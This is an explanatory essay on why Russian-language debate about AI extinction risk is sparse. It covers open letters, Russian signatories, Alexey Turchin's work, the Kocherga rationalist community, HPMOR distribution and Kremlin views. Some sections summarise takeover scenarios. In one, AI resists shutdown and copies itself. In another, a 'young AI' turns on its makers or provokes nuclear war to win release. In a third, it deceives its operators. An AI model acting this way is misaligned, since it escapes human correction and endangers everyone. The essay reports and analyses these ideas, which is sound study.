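# Russian-language debate on whether AI could destroy humanity, and why there is so little of it

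## What the warnings claim and how thin the Russian debate is

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI kills all humans or permanently ends humanity's control over its future. In English-speaking countries, the idea moved from specialist circles into national politics in 2023, and institutes, campaigns and draft laws now deal with it. The Russian-language discussion is far smaller. Russian readers can easily learn what foreign scientists fear, but few Russian-speaking authors argue about the danger themselves, and organised work on it is rare. Possible explanations include censorship, the emigration of specialists, sanctions, the war against Ukraine, and habits of thought that predate all of these. No known study has directly measured how scarce the discussion is or what causes the scarcity.

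### The argument for existential risk

Several leading AI companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work at a human level. People who fear human extinction see AGI as a step toward more capable systems, because it could also do AI research. It could help design a better system, which could then design an even better one. Specialists call this recursive self-improvement, and some expect it to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.

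Engineers train a modern AI system on examples and feedback until it behaves well in tests, rather than writing its aims into it as instructions, and good behaviour in tests is compatible with more than one underlying aim. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. In DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, described two ways it could go wrong. An AI system could adopt subgoals that help it reach the target a human has set but cause too much harm. Further ahead, something like evolutionary pressure could make AI systems behave more selfishly, as animals do, to secure their own survival. Even without such pressure, almost any target gives a system a reason to gather resources and to stay switched on, since it cannot finish the job once turned off.

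Neither mechanism requires the system to hate people or to be conscious, which popular accounts often miss. Lyubov Sokovikova (Соковикова, 2023) began *Уничтожит ли нас искусственный интеллект и почему некоторые ученые считают, что да?* ("Will artificial intelligence destroy us, and why do some scientists think so?") by telling Russian readers that there is no proof that neural networks can acquire consciousness and rebuild the world to suit themselves. That may be so, but the argument doesn't depend on consciousness, just as a chess program can win without any inner life that anyone knows of.

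In the last step, people lose the ability to correct mistakes. When an ordinary program fails, its operators can switch it off and repair it. A system much more capable than its operators might hide the fault, copy itself elsewhere or persuade someone to leave it running. If it did, people might be unable to recover from the first serious failure.

Those who accept this reasoning still disagree about the odds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has been warning about superintelligence since the early 2000s, expects extinction by default because he thinks nobody can solve alignment in time. In September 2026, Evgeny Lazovsky (Лазовский) reported in *ИИ может уничтожить человечество в ближайшее десятилетие* ("AI could destroy humanity in the coming decade") that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the probability that AI kills everyone within ten years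 at more than 10 per cent. These estimates are personal judgements, and there is no agreed way to calculate them.

Critics reject the premises as well as the numbers. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found many bold claims with little support, loose comparisons between machines and people, and hardly any attention to the companies and infrastructure on which AI depends. Other critics they cite regard the idea of uncontrollable AI as scientifically unfounded and say it draws money and regulation away from present harms such as monopoly power and the policing of vulnerable groups. The review is a fair warning about the academic literature but a weaker verdict on the whole argument, because much of the case for existential risk appears in books and blogs, which the reviewers deliberately left out. The two sides disagree largely about whether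 a system can become generally capable without its makers understanding its aims, and whether they would notice in time.

### Three public statements

Most people outside the field met this argument through three short texts that American organisations published between 2023 and 2025. The earliest was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories would not act. They also asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and argued that unelected technology executives should not decide the matter. The letter drew 31,810 signatures. In its *FAQs about FLI's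 Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it was not seeking a ban on AI research in general or on products already on the market. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, put the warning in a single sentence, which said that lowering the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it on the day of its release, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. The statement was hard to dismiss because of who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all of which were building the technology, along with Bengio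 and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists in the world.

The third text, released by the Future of Life Institute on 22 October 2025, went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* gives the wording and mentions human extinction among the dangers. By the institute's count, almost 65,000 people signed within the month, and the total later reached 134,015. Signatories included Nobel laureates, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety in its *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

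Politicians took up the subject quickly. Bareis and colleagues recount that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction to the European Parliament in September 2023. In California, the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests and made large developers liable for harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. By September 2026, American lawmakers were discussing a bill to suspend the development of superintelligence.

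### Signatories in Russia

The public list of signatories to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* includes two people who clearly belong to Russian institutions. Albert Efimov signed as chief of research at the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence, and Andrey Gavrilov as an associate professor at Novosibirsk State Technical University. Anatolii Smirnov may be a third. He is listed as president of a "National Institut for International Global Security", with no country given. Efimov also appears seventeenth in a shorter list of 50 signatories that the Center for AI Safety has displayed, a little below Sam Altman and Bill Gates.

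Signatories of Russian origin who work abroad are a separate group. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, were both born in Russia and left as children. Alexey Dosovitskiy signed from Google DeepMind and Lex Fridman from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They made their careers in the American and British technology world, so their signatures are evidence of opinion there but offer little evidence of what people in Russia argue. The list gives employers but not birthplaces, so it can't be used to produce a full count of Russian-born signatories.

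Two is a low number compared with other countries. At least five academics at Chinese institutions signed, including Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University, as did at least four from universities in the Czech Republic, a far smaller country. The Global Call for AI Red Lines later appealed for internationally agreed limits on AI. The initial signatories in its *Individual Signatories* include people from Tsinghua and from organisations in Nigeria, Tanzania and Indonesia, but none who gives a Russian institution.

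Signatures are a rough measure, though. An American organisation collected them in English, and whether scholars signed depended partly on whether anyone had asked them. A Russian academic who did not sign may have thought the warning foolish, never have heard of it, or preferred not to appear on an American list in the second year of the war. The count also covers only the extinction statement, so it does not show how many Russians were among the much larger number of people who signed the other two.

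### Relaying a warning and arguing about it

A relayed warning is a Russian-language report of what a foreign figure said about AI danger, with no argument added. One example is Lazovsky's article on Hubinger for Lifehacker, a popular Russian advice site. It covered a resignation at Anthropic, Hubinger's estimate, the 2023 statement and the bills before American lawmakers. It informed readers reasonably well about a dispute among foreigners, but it quoted no Russian specialist and took no side. By late 2026 such reports are common in Russian. The claim that the debate is scarce therefore applies to home-grown argument and organised work, not to information.

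A home-grown argument is one that a Russian-speaking author makes, in his or her own name, for or against the warnings. *Letter from Billionaires* (2023), which the Russian-language science outlet T-Invariant published shortly after the pause letter, contains four such responses, all hostile to the pause letter. Elena Bunina, a mathematician at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argued that a freeze would drive the work underground, where people would use it for harm, and would also halt the effort to agree on ethical rules. Anton Kuznetsov, a philosopher at Moscow State University, thought no power could stop the research and read the letter as a bid for attention and investment. Andrey Sebrant, a marketing director at the Russian technology company Yandex, attributed the letter to Elon Musk's old grievance against OpenAI and compared the Future of Life Institute to a cult.

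Only the science writer Vladimir Gubailovsky asked outright whether anything threatened humanity. He answered by citing Bill Gates's enthusiasm for ChatGPT, and added that the harms were so far a vague premonition while the benefits were obvious. Gates signed the extinction statement two months later. The four commentators made reasonable points about whether a pause could work and who might profit from one, but none addressed the central claim, that people might be unable to correct a system more capable than themselves. These were brief reactions to a news event, two of them taken from Telegram channels, so they are a poor guide to what the commentators might have written at length.

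Russian academics have also written about AI risk themselves. Alexei Semenov (Семенов, 2023), in *Искусственный интеллект в обществе* ("Artificial intelligence in society"), reviewed the main public documents expressing concern about AI for a journal of the Russian Academy of Sciences. *Why Badly Trained AI Is a Bigger Threat Than a Robot Uprising*, an account of a seminar at HSE University, a leading university in Moscow, reaches the sceptical conclusion stated in its title. Texts like these show that AI risk in the broad sense is an ordinary subject in Russia, but it is hard to find authors who address the narrower question of extinction.

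### What to count

We can judge how scarce the Russian debate is only by counting something, and authors and books are the simplest things to count. In the notes to the pause letter alone, the Future of Life Institute cited four English-language books for general readers or scholars, by Nick Bostrom, Brian Christian, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 papers, which gives some idea of the academic debate, but they accepted only papers in English, so their review has no figure for Russian. We can also count parliamentary proposals comparable to SB 1047 and signatures on public statements.

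Organisations matter because they keep people discussing a subject between news events. In the English-speaking world, rationalists and effective altruists did much of the early organising. The rationalists are the community around the website LessWrong and Yudkowsky's writings. Effective altruism is a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, and it funds much work on AI risk. In Russia, the first group to discuss extinction by AI was the transhumanists, who want technology to extend human life and abilities. The writer Alexey Turchin came from this group.

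Russia's largest AI conference, AI Journey, shows what the country's AI profession considers important. The state-controlled bank Sber holds it every year in Moscow, and Vladimir Putin usually speaks. A frequent theme is AI sovereignty, the state's aim of running on domestic models that no foreign power can switch off or steer. Alexander Vedyakhin, Sber's first deputy chief executive, told the Reuters reporters Fabrichnaya and Bryanski at the conference that a new "nuclear club" of countries with their own language models was forming. He made the comparison because of the power AI gives to those who have it, whereas the signatories of the extinction statement had compared AI with nuclear war because both could kill on a vast scale.

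Counting by language gives a different result from counting by country, because many Russian-speaking authors live abroad and Russian-language exile media publish from outside Russia for readers on both sides of the border. The Russian state can declare a person or group it considers to be under foreign influence a foreign agent, which brings labelling duties and bans. It can also declare a foreign or international body an undesirable organisation, which makes it an offence to take part in that body's work. An argument published in Berlin or Tel Aviv may therefore be risky to share in Russia, even though it belongs to the Russian-language debate.

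Nobody has catalogued every Russian book, seminar and channel that deals with extinction by AI, so the evidence on all these measures comes from documented cases. Telegram, where Kuznetsov and Sebrant first posted their comments, is especially hard to survey. A few overlooked authors would change this assessment only slightly, but an overlooked institute or bill in the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, would change it a lot.

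## Russian authors, translators and communities who take the danger seriously

Most of the Russian speakers who have argued in their own names that AI could kill everyone came from overlapping circles. Transhumanists took up the subject in the 2000s. In the 2010s, rationalists provided a place in Moscow to meet and discuss it, and some of them also tried to start an effective altruist movement. People in these circles made a detailed and sometimes original case for worry, but they wrote much of it in English, and little of their organised work in Russia continued after 2022.

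### The transhumanists and Alexey Turchin

Danila Medvedev, Valeria Pride, Igor Kiriluk and Igor Artyukhov organised the Russian Transhumanist Movement around 2003. Pride ran KrioRus, a company that freezes people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Kiriluk translated the British philosopher David Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering through technology, and helped to organise Moscow's first meeting on effective altruism around 2013. He spent years introducing visionaries, scientists and officials to one another, and died in 2022. Extinction was a natural worry for this group, since people who hope to live for centuries need civilisation to last that long.

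Alexey Turchin, who studied physics and art history at Moscow State University, became the group's main writer on the subject. He began partly as a translator. *Alexei Valerievich Turchin*, his biographical page at the Lifeboat Foundation, an American organisation concerned with threats to humanity, lists the papers he translated into Russian. They include Yudkowsky's on AI as a factor in global risk, Bostrom's on existential risks, and another on the systematic errors people make when judging such dangers. Turchin was still writing his own book on the subject at the time, so the translations probably date from 2008 or earlier. Russian readers could therefore study some of the field's founding texts years before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide English-speaking audience.

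That book was *Structure of the Global Catastrophe* (2008), on the risks of human extinction in the twenty-first century. Turchin wrote it in Russian and self-published it through Lulu, and Bostrom's institute at Oxford listed it among its publications. In the same year, the publisher Evropa released his 320-page *Война и еще 25 сценариев конца света* ("War and 25 more end-of-the-world scenarios").

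Turchin collected every way humanity might die out, however strange, and then sorted them. In *A map: typology of human extinction risks*, he recalled taking the manuscript of the first book to a geologist. They ended up discussing a hypothetical probe of at least 60,000 tons of molten iron that would melt its way to the Earth's core. One critic had warned that the channel behind it might let the core release its gases catastrophically.

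Turchin was equally thorough about AI. In an article called "Is SETI dangerous?", he argued that searching for extraterrestrial signals could lead to disaster. An alien civilisation that had developed AI could broadcast the program by radio. The signal would start with simple video that taught the recipients a language and promised them great benefits if they ran the code. A young civilisation that did so would be running a hostile AI on its own computers. The reasoning is valid, but it assumes that aliens exist, that they send such a signal and that the recipients are gullible enough to run the program. A sceptical reader who started with this article might never reach the parts of Turchin's work that don't depend on these assumptions.

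### Danger at each stage of AI development

Turchin set out his fullest argument about AI ten years later, in English, with David Denkenberger, then a researcher at Tennessee State University. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) considered only events that would cause human extinction or the end of civilisation. They identified several dozen cases beyond the two on which they thought public debate had settled: mass unemployment and the "paperclip maximizer", a superintelligence that uses up the world pursuing some arbitrary target, such as making paperclips.

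They sorted these along two scales. The first is the power of the AI system, which they expected to grow over time, so a scenario's place on the scale roughly indicates how long people have to prepare. The second is the agent responsible, which could be a careless programmer, a terrorist, a company that gambles with safety for profit, the AI system itself, or a set of rivals whose individually sensible choices together lead to disaster. Knowing the agent helps people decide whom to regulate, watch or restrain.

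At the lowest level of power, AI is narrow: it may outperform people in one field, but it has no general intelligence and cannot improve itself. Turchin and Denkenberger used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, to show how such a system could still do great harm. A more advanced version could hold its takings in cryptocurrency, pay people to install it on other computers, and pay programmers to add new abilities. The program would then improve without understanding how, because the programmers would do the work. Turchin and Denkenberger doubted that a narrow AI virus attacking one kind of target could cause extinction. They thought a global catastrophe possible if many such viruses appeared together, or if someone designed one to enter almost every computerised system and do as much damage as possible.

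Their main addition to earlier theory is a stage they called young AI, when a system is slightly more capable than people and has started to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. It might first improve itself with human help, then begin to act against its makers (the "treacherous turn") while they still confine it, and later hide on the internet. In one scenario, a confined system provokes a nuclear war so that its operators will release it, hoping it can help them win. In another, it invents a danger and persuades them that only a free AI can prevent it.

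The argument for fearing this stage is stronger than the individual stories. A young system would have little time, because its owners could switch it off and a rival system could overtake it, and it would lack the ability to find an elegant solution. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore expected it to use crude measures, whereas a more advanced system might take control without killing anyone. They added that systems with kind aims and systems with harmful aims would behave almost identically at first, since both would need to survive before pursuing anything else. If that is right, giving a system good aims offers less protection in this period than one might hope.

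They also estimated how much time the first such system would have before the next one appeared. If 100 teams are working on AGI and their finish dates are spread evenly over two years, about seven days separate one team's success from the next (730 days divided by 100). A week might not be enough for the first system to gain a decisive lead, so several could emerge almost together and fight, with people caught in between.

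The result depends almost entirely on the number of teams. The paper counts only about ten main players, and if those are the only serious contenders, the same division gives 73 days. It partly answers this objection by arguing that the first launch would provoke rivals to launch before they were ready. The calculation is useful for showing why a race matters, but not for estimating how long the gap would be.

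In the mature stage, an AI system or a small group of them controls the world. This stage includes the most familiar scenarios. In one, designers tell a system to make people happy and to measure happiness by counting smiles, so it fills the universe with printed smiles. Turchin and Denkenberger added the possibility that the system stops because it develops a fault, enters an endless loop or finishes its task. By then people might depend on it for their infrastructure, for implants in their brains and for protection against other AI systems, and all of these would fail at once. The authors considered this unlikely but thought other researchers had neglected it.

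Together, the stages give good reason not to rely on any one safeguard. Rules for companies would not stop a terrorist. An AI system that obeys its owner perfectly is dangerous if the owner wants to kill. Methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably do little against a narrow virus, which depends on the people who use it. The authors concluded that there is "no one simple solution to the problem of AI safety". They described AI as "millions of times more powerful than nuclear weapons" and expected that their list had missed some of the worst dangers.

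However, a long list of scenarios does not make a catastrophe likely. Turchin and Denkenberger left the probability of each scenario to future work. Many of the scenarios also share an assumption, such as rapid self-improvement, so doubt about that assumption weakens every scenario that relies on it. They took their dates from a survey of AI researchers published in 2017, so the order of the stages is more useful than the timetable.

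Turchin himself also observed in later notes that today's power stations, mines and factories cannot run without people, so an AI system that killed everyone would soon lose its own supplies. It would first have to build robots or microscopic machines, or keep some people alive to work for it. He also noted that a system planning to hide its intentions has to think about hiding them before it has begun to hide anything, and its makers could catch it then. Neither point refutes the argument, but both are reasons a catastrophe could be harder to bring about than the scenarios suggest.

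Turchin and Denkenberger also saw risks in delay. They thought that if fear of superintelligence held back a powerful system of global control for decades, other dangers would grow, above all engineered diseases. This is awkward for supporters of a long ban, who would have to weigh one possible extinction against another.

Turchin and Denkenberger took some of their examples from writers whom Soviet readers knew well. In his non-fiction book *Summa Technologiae*, the Polish author Stanisław Lem imagined an AI adviser asked to stop population growth. It recommends a toothpaste and, separately, a treatment for baldness, each harmless alone but dangerous in combination. The adviser isn't trying to hurt anyone; it has only found an efficient answer. The idea of a superior power that does people an incomprehensible good against their will came from the Soviet novelists Arkady and Boris Strugatsky.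 The worry about a literal-minded or overbearing machine was therefore present in Russian culture long before Yudkowsky wrote about it.

### A newsletter about Russia for readers abroad

In 2019 Turchin started a quarterly newsletter on Russia and existential risks. He reasoned that Russia combined advanced technology with poor management, a high tolerance of risk and a determination to catch up militarily with the West and China, so a global catastrophe could easily be connected with it. Yet most of the work on prevention took place in the United States, Britain and Sweden, and even excellent policies there might not help if the disaster began elsewhere.

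Turchin wrote the newsletter in English to inform Western readers, and posted it on LessWrong, Reddit and Facebook. When a reader asked whether it had started as a Russian text for Russian transhumanists and rationalists, he said no. He estimated that 90 per cent of his Russian friends could read English, and said they probably already knew most of the news from Russian media. The newsletter therefore added little to the discussion in Russian, even though it was published regularly by the country's most prolific author on extinction.

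AI was a minor subject in the newsletter. Only one of the seven news items in the first issue was about AI, and others covered a submarine fire, burning forests and a nuclear accident in the north. The autumn 2019 issue devoted one of its four sections to AI. Turchin reported there that speakers at AI Journey had made ritual remarks about ethics and had not mentioned alignment. By 2021 the AI section was gone, and in *Russian x-risks newsletter summer 2021*, Turchin (posting as avturchin, 2021) found few relevant events to report in Russia and wrote about covid, forest fires and aircraft crashes.

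The last known issue is the *Russian x-risk newsletter March 2022 update* (2022), which Turchin posted soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He gave AI one sentence, judging that export restrictions would prevent Russia from building new supercomputers and so lower the danger of a hostile Russian AGI. The rest is mostly about nuclear escalation, hunger and oil. He does not seem to have announced an end to the series.

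The newsletter followed events, and Russia had more nuclear accidents than advances in AI, so the small share given to AI doesn't mean that Turchin thought the danger small. It suggests that there was little AI news to report. In nearly three years, the main AI items were speeches, a national strategy and a language model from Sber.

### Kocherga and the Moscow rationalists

The rationalists reached more people than Turchin did. *We Don't Drink Vodka (LW Moscow report)* reports that its writer first gathered Moscow readers of LessWrong in May 2012 and that attendance grew from five people to 17. They met at first in a Subway restaurant and already had a website with Russian translations of Yudkowsky's essays. Turchin also helped organise meetings in 2011 and 2012.

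The fullest account of what followed comes from Vyacheslav Matyukhin, a programmer who joined in January 2013 and found the group a room in the offices of his employer, Yandex. Matyukhin (2018) recalled in *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow* that by mid-2014 meetings usually drew 30 to 40 people. In September 2015 he and a fellow member opened a permanent home for the group in a four-room semi-basement. They called it Kocherga, Russian for "fireplace poker", after the story that Ludwig Wittgenstein once brandished one during an argument with Karl Popper. It was an anti-café, a type of business common in Russia, where visitors pay for their time and get free tea, biscuits and board games. In an interview with HSE, the co-founder described it as "a place for nerds to work on their own strange things".

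By 2018 Kocherga was holding 40 to 50 events a month, each attended by three to 30 people. Its staff had run a two-day workshop about 15 times since 2016 and trained more than 150 people. The workshop drew on methods from the Center for Applied Rationality, an American organisation that teaches people to reason and plan better. Participants learned to imagine how a plan might fail, estimate probabilities and compare the expected value of their options. The wider Russian community had an online chat with more than 1,500 registered members, about 50 of whom wrote in a given week. Its site, LessWrong.ru, received 800 visitors a day, and its page on the social network VK had 13,000 followers.

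These numbers are respectable for a specialised hobby, but they overstate interest in human extinction. Matyukhin's example of a typical week included a mathematics seminar, a class on nonviolent communication, a club for reading Yudkowsky's essays and a discussion of the Great Depression, but no event about AI. Kocherga taught habits of thought that might lead someone to take the danger seriously, and left people to draw their own conclusions about it.

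Kocherga was short of money throughout. It cost about $8,700 a month to run, including $3,500 in rent, and earned between $6,000 and $9,000. Matyukhin covered the initial costs and most of the losses from his savings, which came from Yandex stock worth between $50,000 and $100,000. By the summer of 2018 he had cash for perhaps two or three more months and was asking foreign readers for donations. He estimated that another $2,000 a month would keep it safely open. In the discussion of *Kocherga's leaflet* (2019), he said the EA Meta Fund, one of the movement's grant-makers, had turned down an early application and pointed him to another programme.

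His attempts to build an effective altruist group went worse. In 2016 five or six people formed a team and translated parts of the movement's handbook, but could not agree on what to do next. Those who saw AI safety as the only cause worth pursuing wanted to study mathematics and computer science and eventually move abroad to work somewhere like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. Others wanted to work on problems closer to home. At the time, the movement usually advised people to take a well-paid job and give away much of the salary. This had little appeal in a country where a software engineer at a large company might take home about $20,000 a year. The team broke up for lack of time and shared purpose, and attempts to restart it had failed by 2018.

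It was easier to interest people in effective altruism than to get them to commit to it. Matyukhin and others ran stalls at science festivals in Moscow and St Petersburg where each visitor chose a charity to receive a small sum. More than 800 people took part at two of these festivals, but effective altruist meetings at Kocherga usually drew five to ten people. Matyukhin thought one energetic organiser with ten hours a week could have made a large difference, but he was not sure the community had one.

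In St Petersburg, Alexey Ivanov gave introductory talks on effective altruism, maintained its Russian web pages and organised meetings on AI safety. In 2018 Matyukhin considered him the movement's main promoter in Russia. The AI safety meetings were closer to a regular Russian discussion of the danger than anything at Kocherga, but there is no known account of what people argued there or when the meetings ended. Sasha Berezhnoi, a co-founder of the group EA Russia, now lives in New York and runs EA Anywhere, an online group for people without a local one.

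Kocherga, which had struggled for money since it opened, closed in stages. It gave up its rooms during the covid pandemic and continued online for about two years. The full-scale invasion of Ukraine then led Matyukhin, its chief organiser, to leave Russia, and the project was mostly dead from that point. About six years after his retrospective, he told a reader that he had recently shut the last chats and archived the website.

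### Mikhail Samin and the Harry Potter books

The most widely read Russian text connected with these ideas is probably the translation of Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which retells the familiar story with a hero who approaches magic as a scientist would. The novel contains very little about AI, but it introduces readers to the way of thinking behind Yudkowsky's warnings. In 2018 Mikhail Samin launched a crowdfunding campaign to print the translation. It had raised $70,000 by the time of Matyukhin's retrospective and, by Samin's account, became the most heavily funded campaign in Russian history.

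Samin printed 63,010 books, or about 21,000 copies of the three-volume novel. About 11,000 copies went to people who had paid for them in the campaign. Kocherga served as the Moscow collection point and handed about 5,000 copies to 3,000 people. It put *Kocherga's leaflet* in each set because most of these people knew the novel but had heard little of LessWrong or effective altruism.

In late 2022 Samin began sending the remaining copies to winners of international and Russian olympiads, the school competitions in subjects such as mathematics, physics and computer science. He said openly that he wanted to promote effective altruism among people "with high potential" and draw their attention to AI safety. Some recipients also asked for and received Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* or *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk.

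In *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian*, Samin proposed giving hundreds of copies of the novel to people who completed a machine learning course at Yandex's School of Data Analysis, one of the country's best routes into the profession. He hoped that if more of them understood the alignment problem, some might later be able to prevent Russia from starting an AI arms race. He wanted to act quickly because a new law against mentions of LGBTQ people in books might have applied to the novel.

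The distribution went well and cost about $5 a copy. According to Samin's website, the books went to thousands of olympiad winners. In early 2025 he had contact details for 1,500 current and former students who had received them, including more than 60 medallists from the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. Libraries had taken another 2,126 copies, and about 6,000 had not yet been given out.

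The only follow-up had been one email about the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented school students. A couple of recipients became fellows. Samin had no time to explain AI risk to the others, and everyone he knew in the Russian-speaking effective altruist community was busy with something else. He publicly asked for a volunteer who understood the danger and spoke Russian, and argued that calling the medallists one by one would do more good than most technical alignment research.

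Not everybody agreed that the medallists were worth the effort. One former medallist replied that medallists were not an especially useful audience and saw no value in giving fan fiction to possible researchers. Another found the plan very reasonable and said the novel had helped bring them into AI safety. As evidence, Samin said that nearly everyone of Russian origin who works on AI safety came to it through the book. He called this anecdotal, and it leaves out the readers who enjoyed the story and went on to do something else. Still, if this is even roughly right, the novel has brought more Russians into the field than any argument addressed to them directly.

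Samin is among the most pessimistic, putting the chance that AI will "literally kill everyone on the planet" at 70 to 85 per cent. He therefore concludes that governments must be able to stop anyone from building superhuman AI until people know how to do it safely. He now runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute and tries to persuade policymakers and the public.

Samin does this from outside Russia. Before he turned to AI, he co-founded the Moscow branch of the democratic movement Vesna, helped Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation and won a case against Russia at the European Court of Human Rights. He thinks the authorities would probably imprison him if he returned. He is a prominent Russian advocate of the strongest version of the warning, but he argues for it mostly in English.

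### Translated books and the websites that remain

Commercial publishers have released much of the central literature in Russian. Mann, Ivanov and Ferber published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2016, Corpus published Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* in 2019, and Alpina Non-fiction published Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2021. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the bluntest book-length statement of the case, came out only in 2025, so even a prompt translation would be too recent to have shaped the Russian debate.

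At least one of these books, Tegmark's, drew a substantial response. Vladimir Smolin of the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics discussed it over 16 pages of a Russian philosophy journal in *Перспективы человека в эпоху технологической сингулярности* ("Human prospects in the age of the technological singularity") (Смолин, 2020). He noted that Tegmark considers the consequences of AI impossible to predict and therefore offers a range of scenarios. Russian readers could thus find the main arguments, and a Russian response to them, without knowing English.

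Volunteers have translated much more. LessWrong.ru had a few hundred posts in Russian by 2018, and Bostrom's website has a Russian version of a short essay on friendly AI. Samin started a project to translate the career guide of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good through their work. LessWrong.ru also carries *Обзор катастрофических рисков ИИ* ("An overview of catastrophic AI risks"), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside. The English original was published in 2023, so volunteers must have translated it after the invasion and after Kocherga had lost its rooms. Translation may have continued after the meetings ended because volunteers can do it from anywhere without paying rent.

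It is unclear how many people use these resources in 2026. The last detailed audience figures are Matyukhin's from 2018, when the community still had a building, paid staff and a calendar of events. Some of the discussion may have moved to Telegram, but follower counts would not separate people who argue about extinction from those who want chatbot news. None of the groups described here is known to have become a local branch of a campaign to pause AI.

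Foreign sympathisers have meanwhile come to associate Russia mainly with war. The *Russia* page of the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, listed 19 posts in late 2024. Most concerned the invasion, nuclear weapons or ways of helping Russians to emigrate. Only one, Samin's request for ideas about what to do with the books, was clearly connected with AI risk.

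## The Kremlin's view that the danger is dependence on foreign AI

Vladimir Putin reaches far more Russians than Turchin or Samin ever has, and he often talks about the dangers of AI, especially the danger that Russia could come to rely on systems that foreigners control. He has also warned about cyberattacks, military uses, "digital totalitarianism" and programs that dodge their restrictions. Still, the Kremlin's main worry is who will control AI, rather than the loss of human control that people who fear extinction worry about.

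### Putin's remarks from 2017 to October 2026

On 1 September 2017, Putin told pupils in Yaroslavl that whoever became the leader in AI would rule the world. But he also said that AI brought threats that were hard to predict as well as enormous opportunities, and that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly. If Russia took the lead, he said, it would share its knowledge, as it did with nuclear technology. Many people abroad took the line about ruling the world as a statement of ambition. Elon Musk responded on Twitter that competition between countries for superiority in AI would be the most likely cause of a third world war.

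At AI Journey in December 2020, Putin said that people had to keep control of machines. Asked whether an AI system could do his job, he answered that nothing artificial has a heart, a soul, compassion or a conscience. He meant this as a reason not to give machines authority. People who fear extinction also imagine a system without a conscience, but they think it might take authority nobody gave it.

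By November 2023 Putin was making much the same argument about dependence as he does now. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Putin to Boost AI Work in Russia to Fight ‘Dangerous’ Western Monopoly* took its title from that year's conference. Two years later, according to Sputnik's *Russia Cannot be Dependent on Foreign AI Networks, It's Matter of Sovereignty* (2025), he said that Russia could not allow a critical dependence on foreign neural networks. His spokesman said the next day that the president did not use AI in his work, according to TASS's *Putin does not use AI in his daily routine*.

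In April 2026 he tied the subject to defence. www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026) describes a meeting where he wanted Russian developers to carry out every stage of building and training foundation models (the large general-purpose models that underlie other products) without relying on foreign libraries of algorithms. This standard is demanding because developers in most countries, Russia included, build such models with PyTorch, a free library that began at the American company Meta.

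On 11 August 2026, in Novosibirsk, Putin asked an AI specialist what threats AI posed to humanity. The specialist replied that Putin personally had nothing to fear, and Putin said he had never been afraid of anything. The exchange sounds like banter and shouldn't be read as policy, but the answer was about Putin rather than humanity. A specialist who thought extinction possible could have used this rare chance to tell the head of state.

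His remarks of 1 October 2026 came closer to the concerns of foreign campaigners. He said the world still had to learn to live and work with AI, in a comment that the business news agency Prime filed under the Valdai Discussion Club, a yearly gathering of Russian and foreign experts. The Moscow news site m24.ru reported that he called "digital totalitarianism" anti-human, gloomy and a dead end. He also proposed international rules for AI, which he said countries should agree on in advance because the technology was developing too fast for anyone to predict the consequences easily.

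That reasoning resembles the case for a pause, but according to Life.ru, Putin wanted rules on the use of AI. The 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a prohibition on its development, since a system that its makers can't control may do harm before anyone puts it to use.

### The speech of 26 November 2026

Putin brought most of these themes together at AI Journey, held at Sber's headquarters in Moscow on 26 November 2026. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan also took part. Part of Putin's speech was about growth. According to a summary by the computing publisher Open Systems, he said AI could help Russia overcome its shortage of people and workers, but warned that it needed colossal investment with no guaranteed return. He also proposed updating the national AI strategy, with a horizon of 2036.

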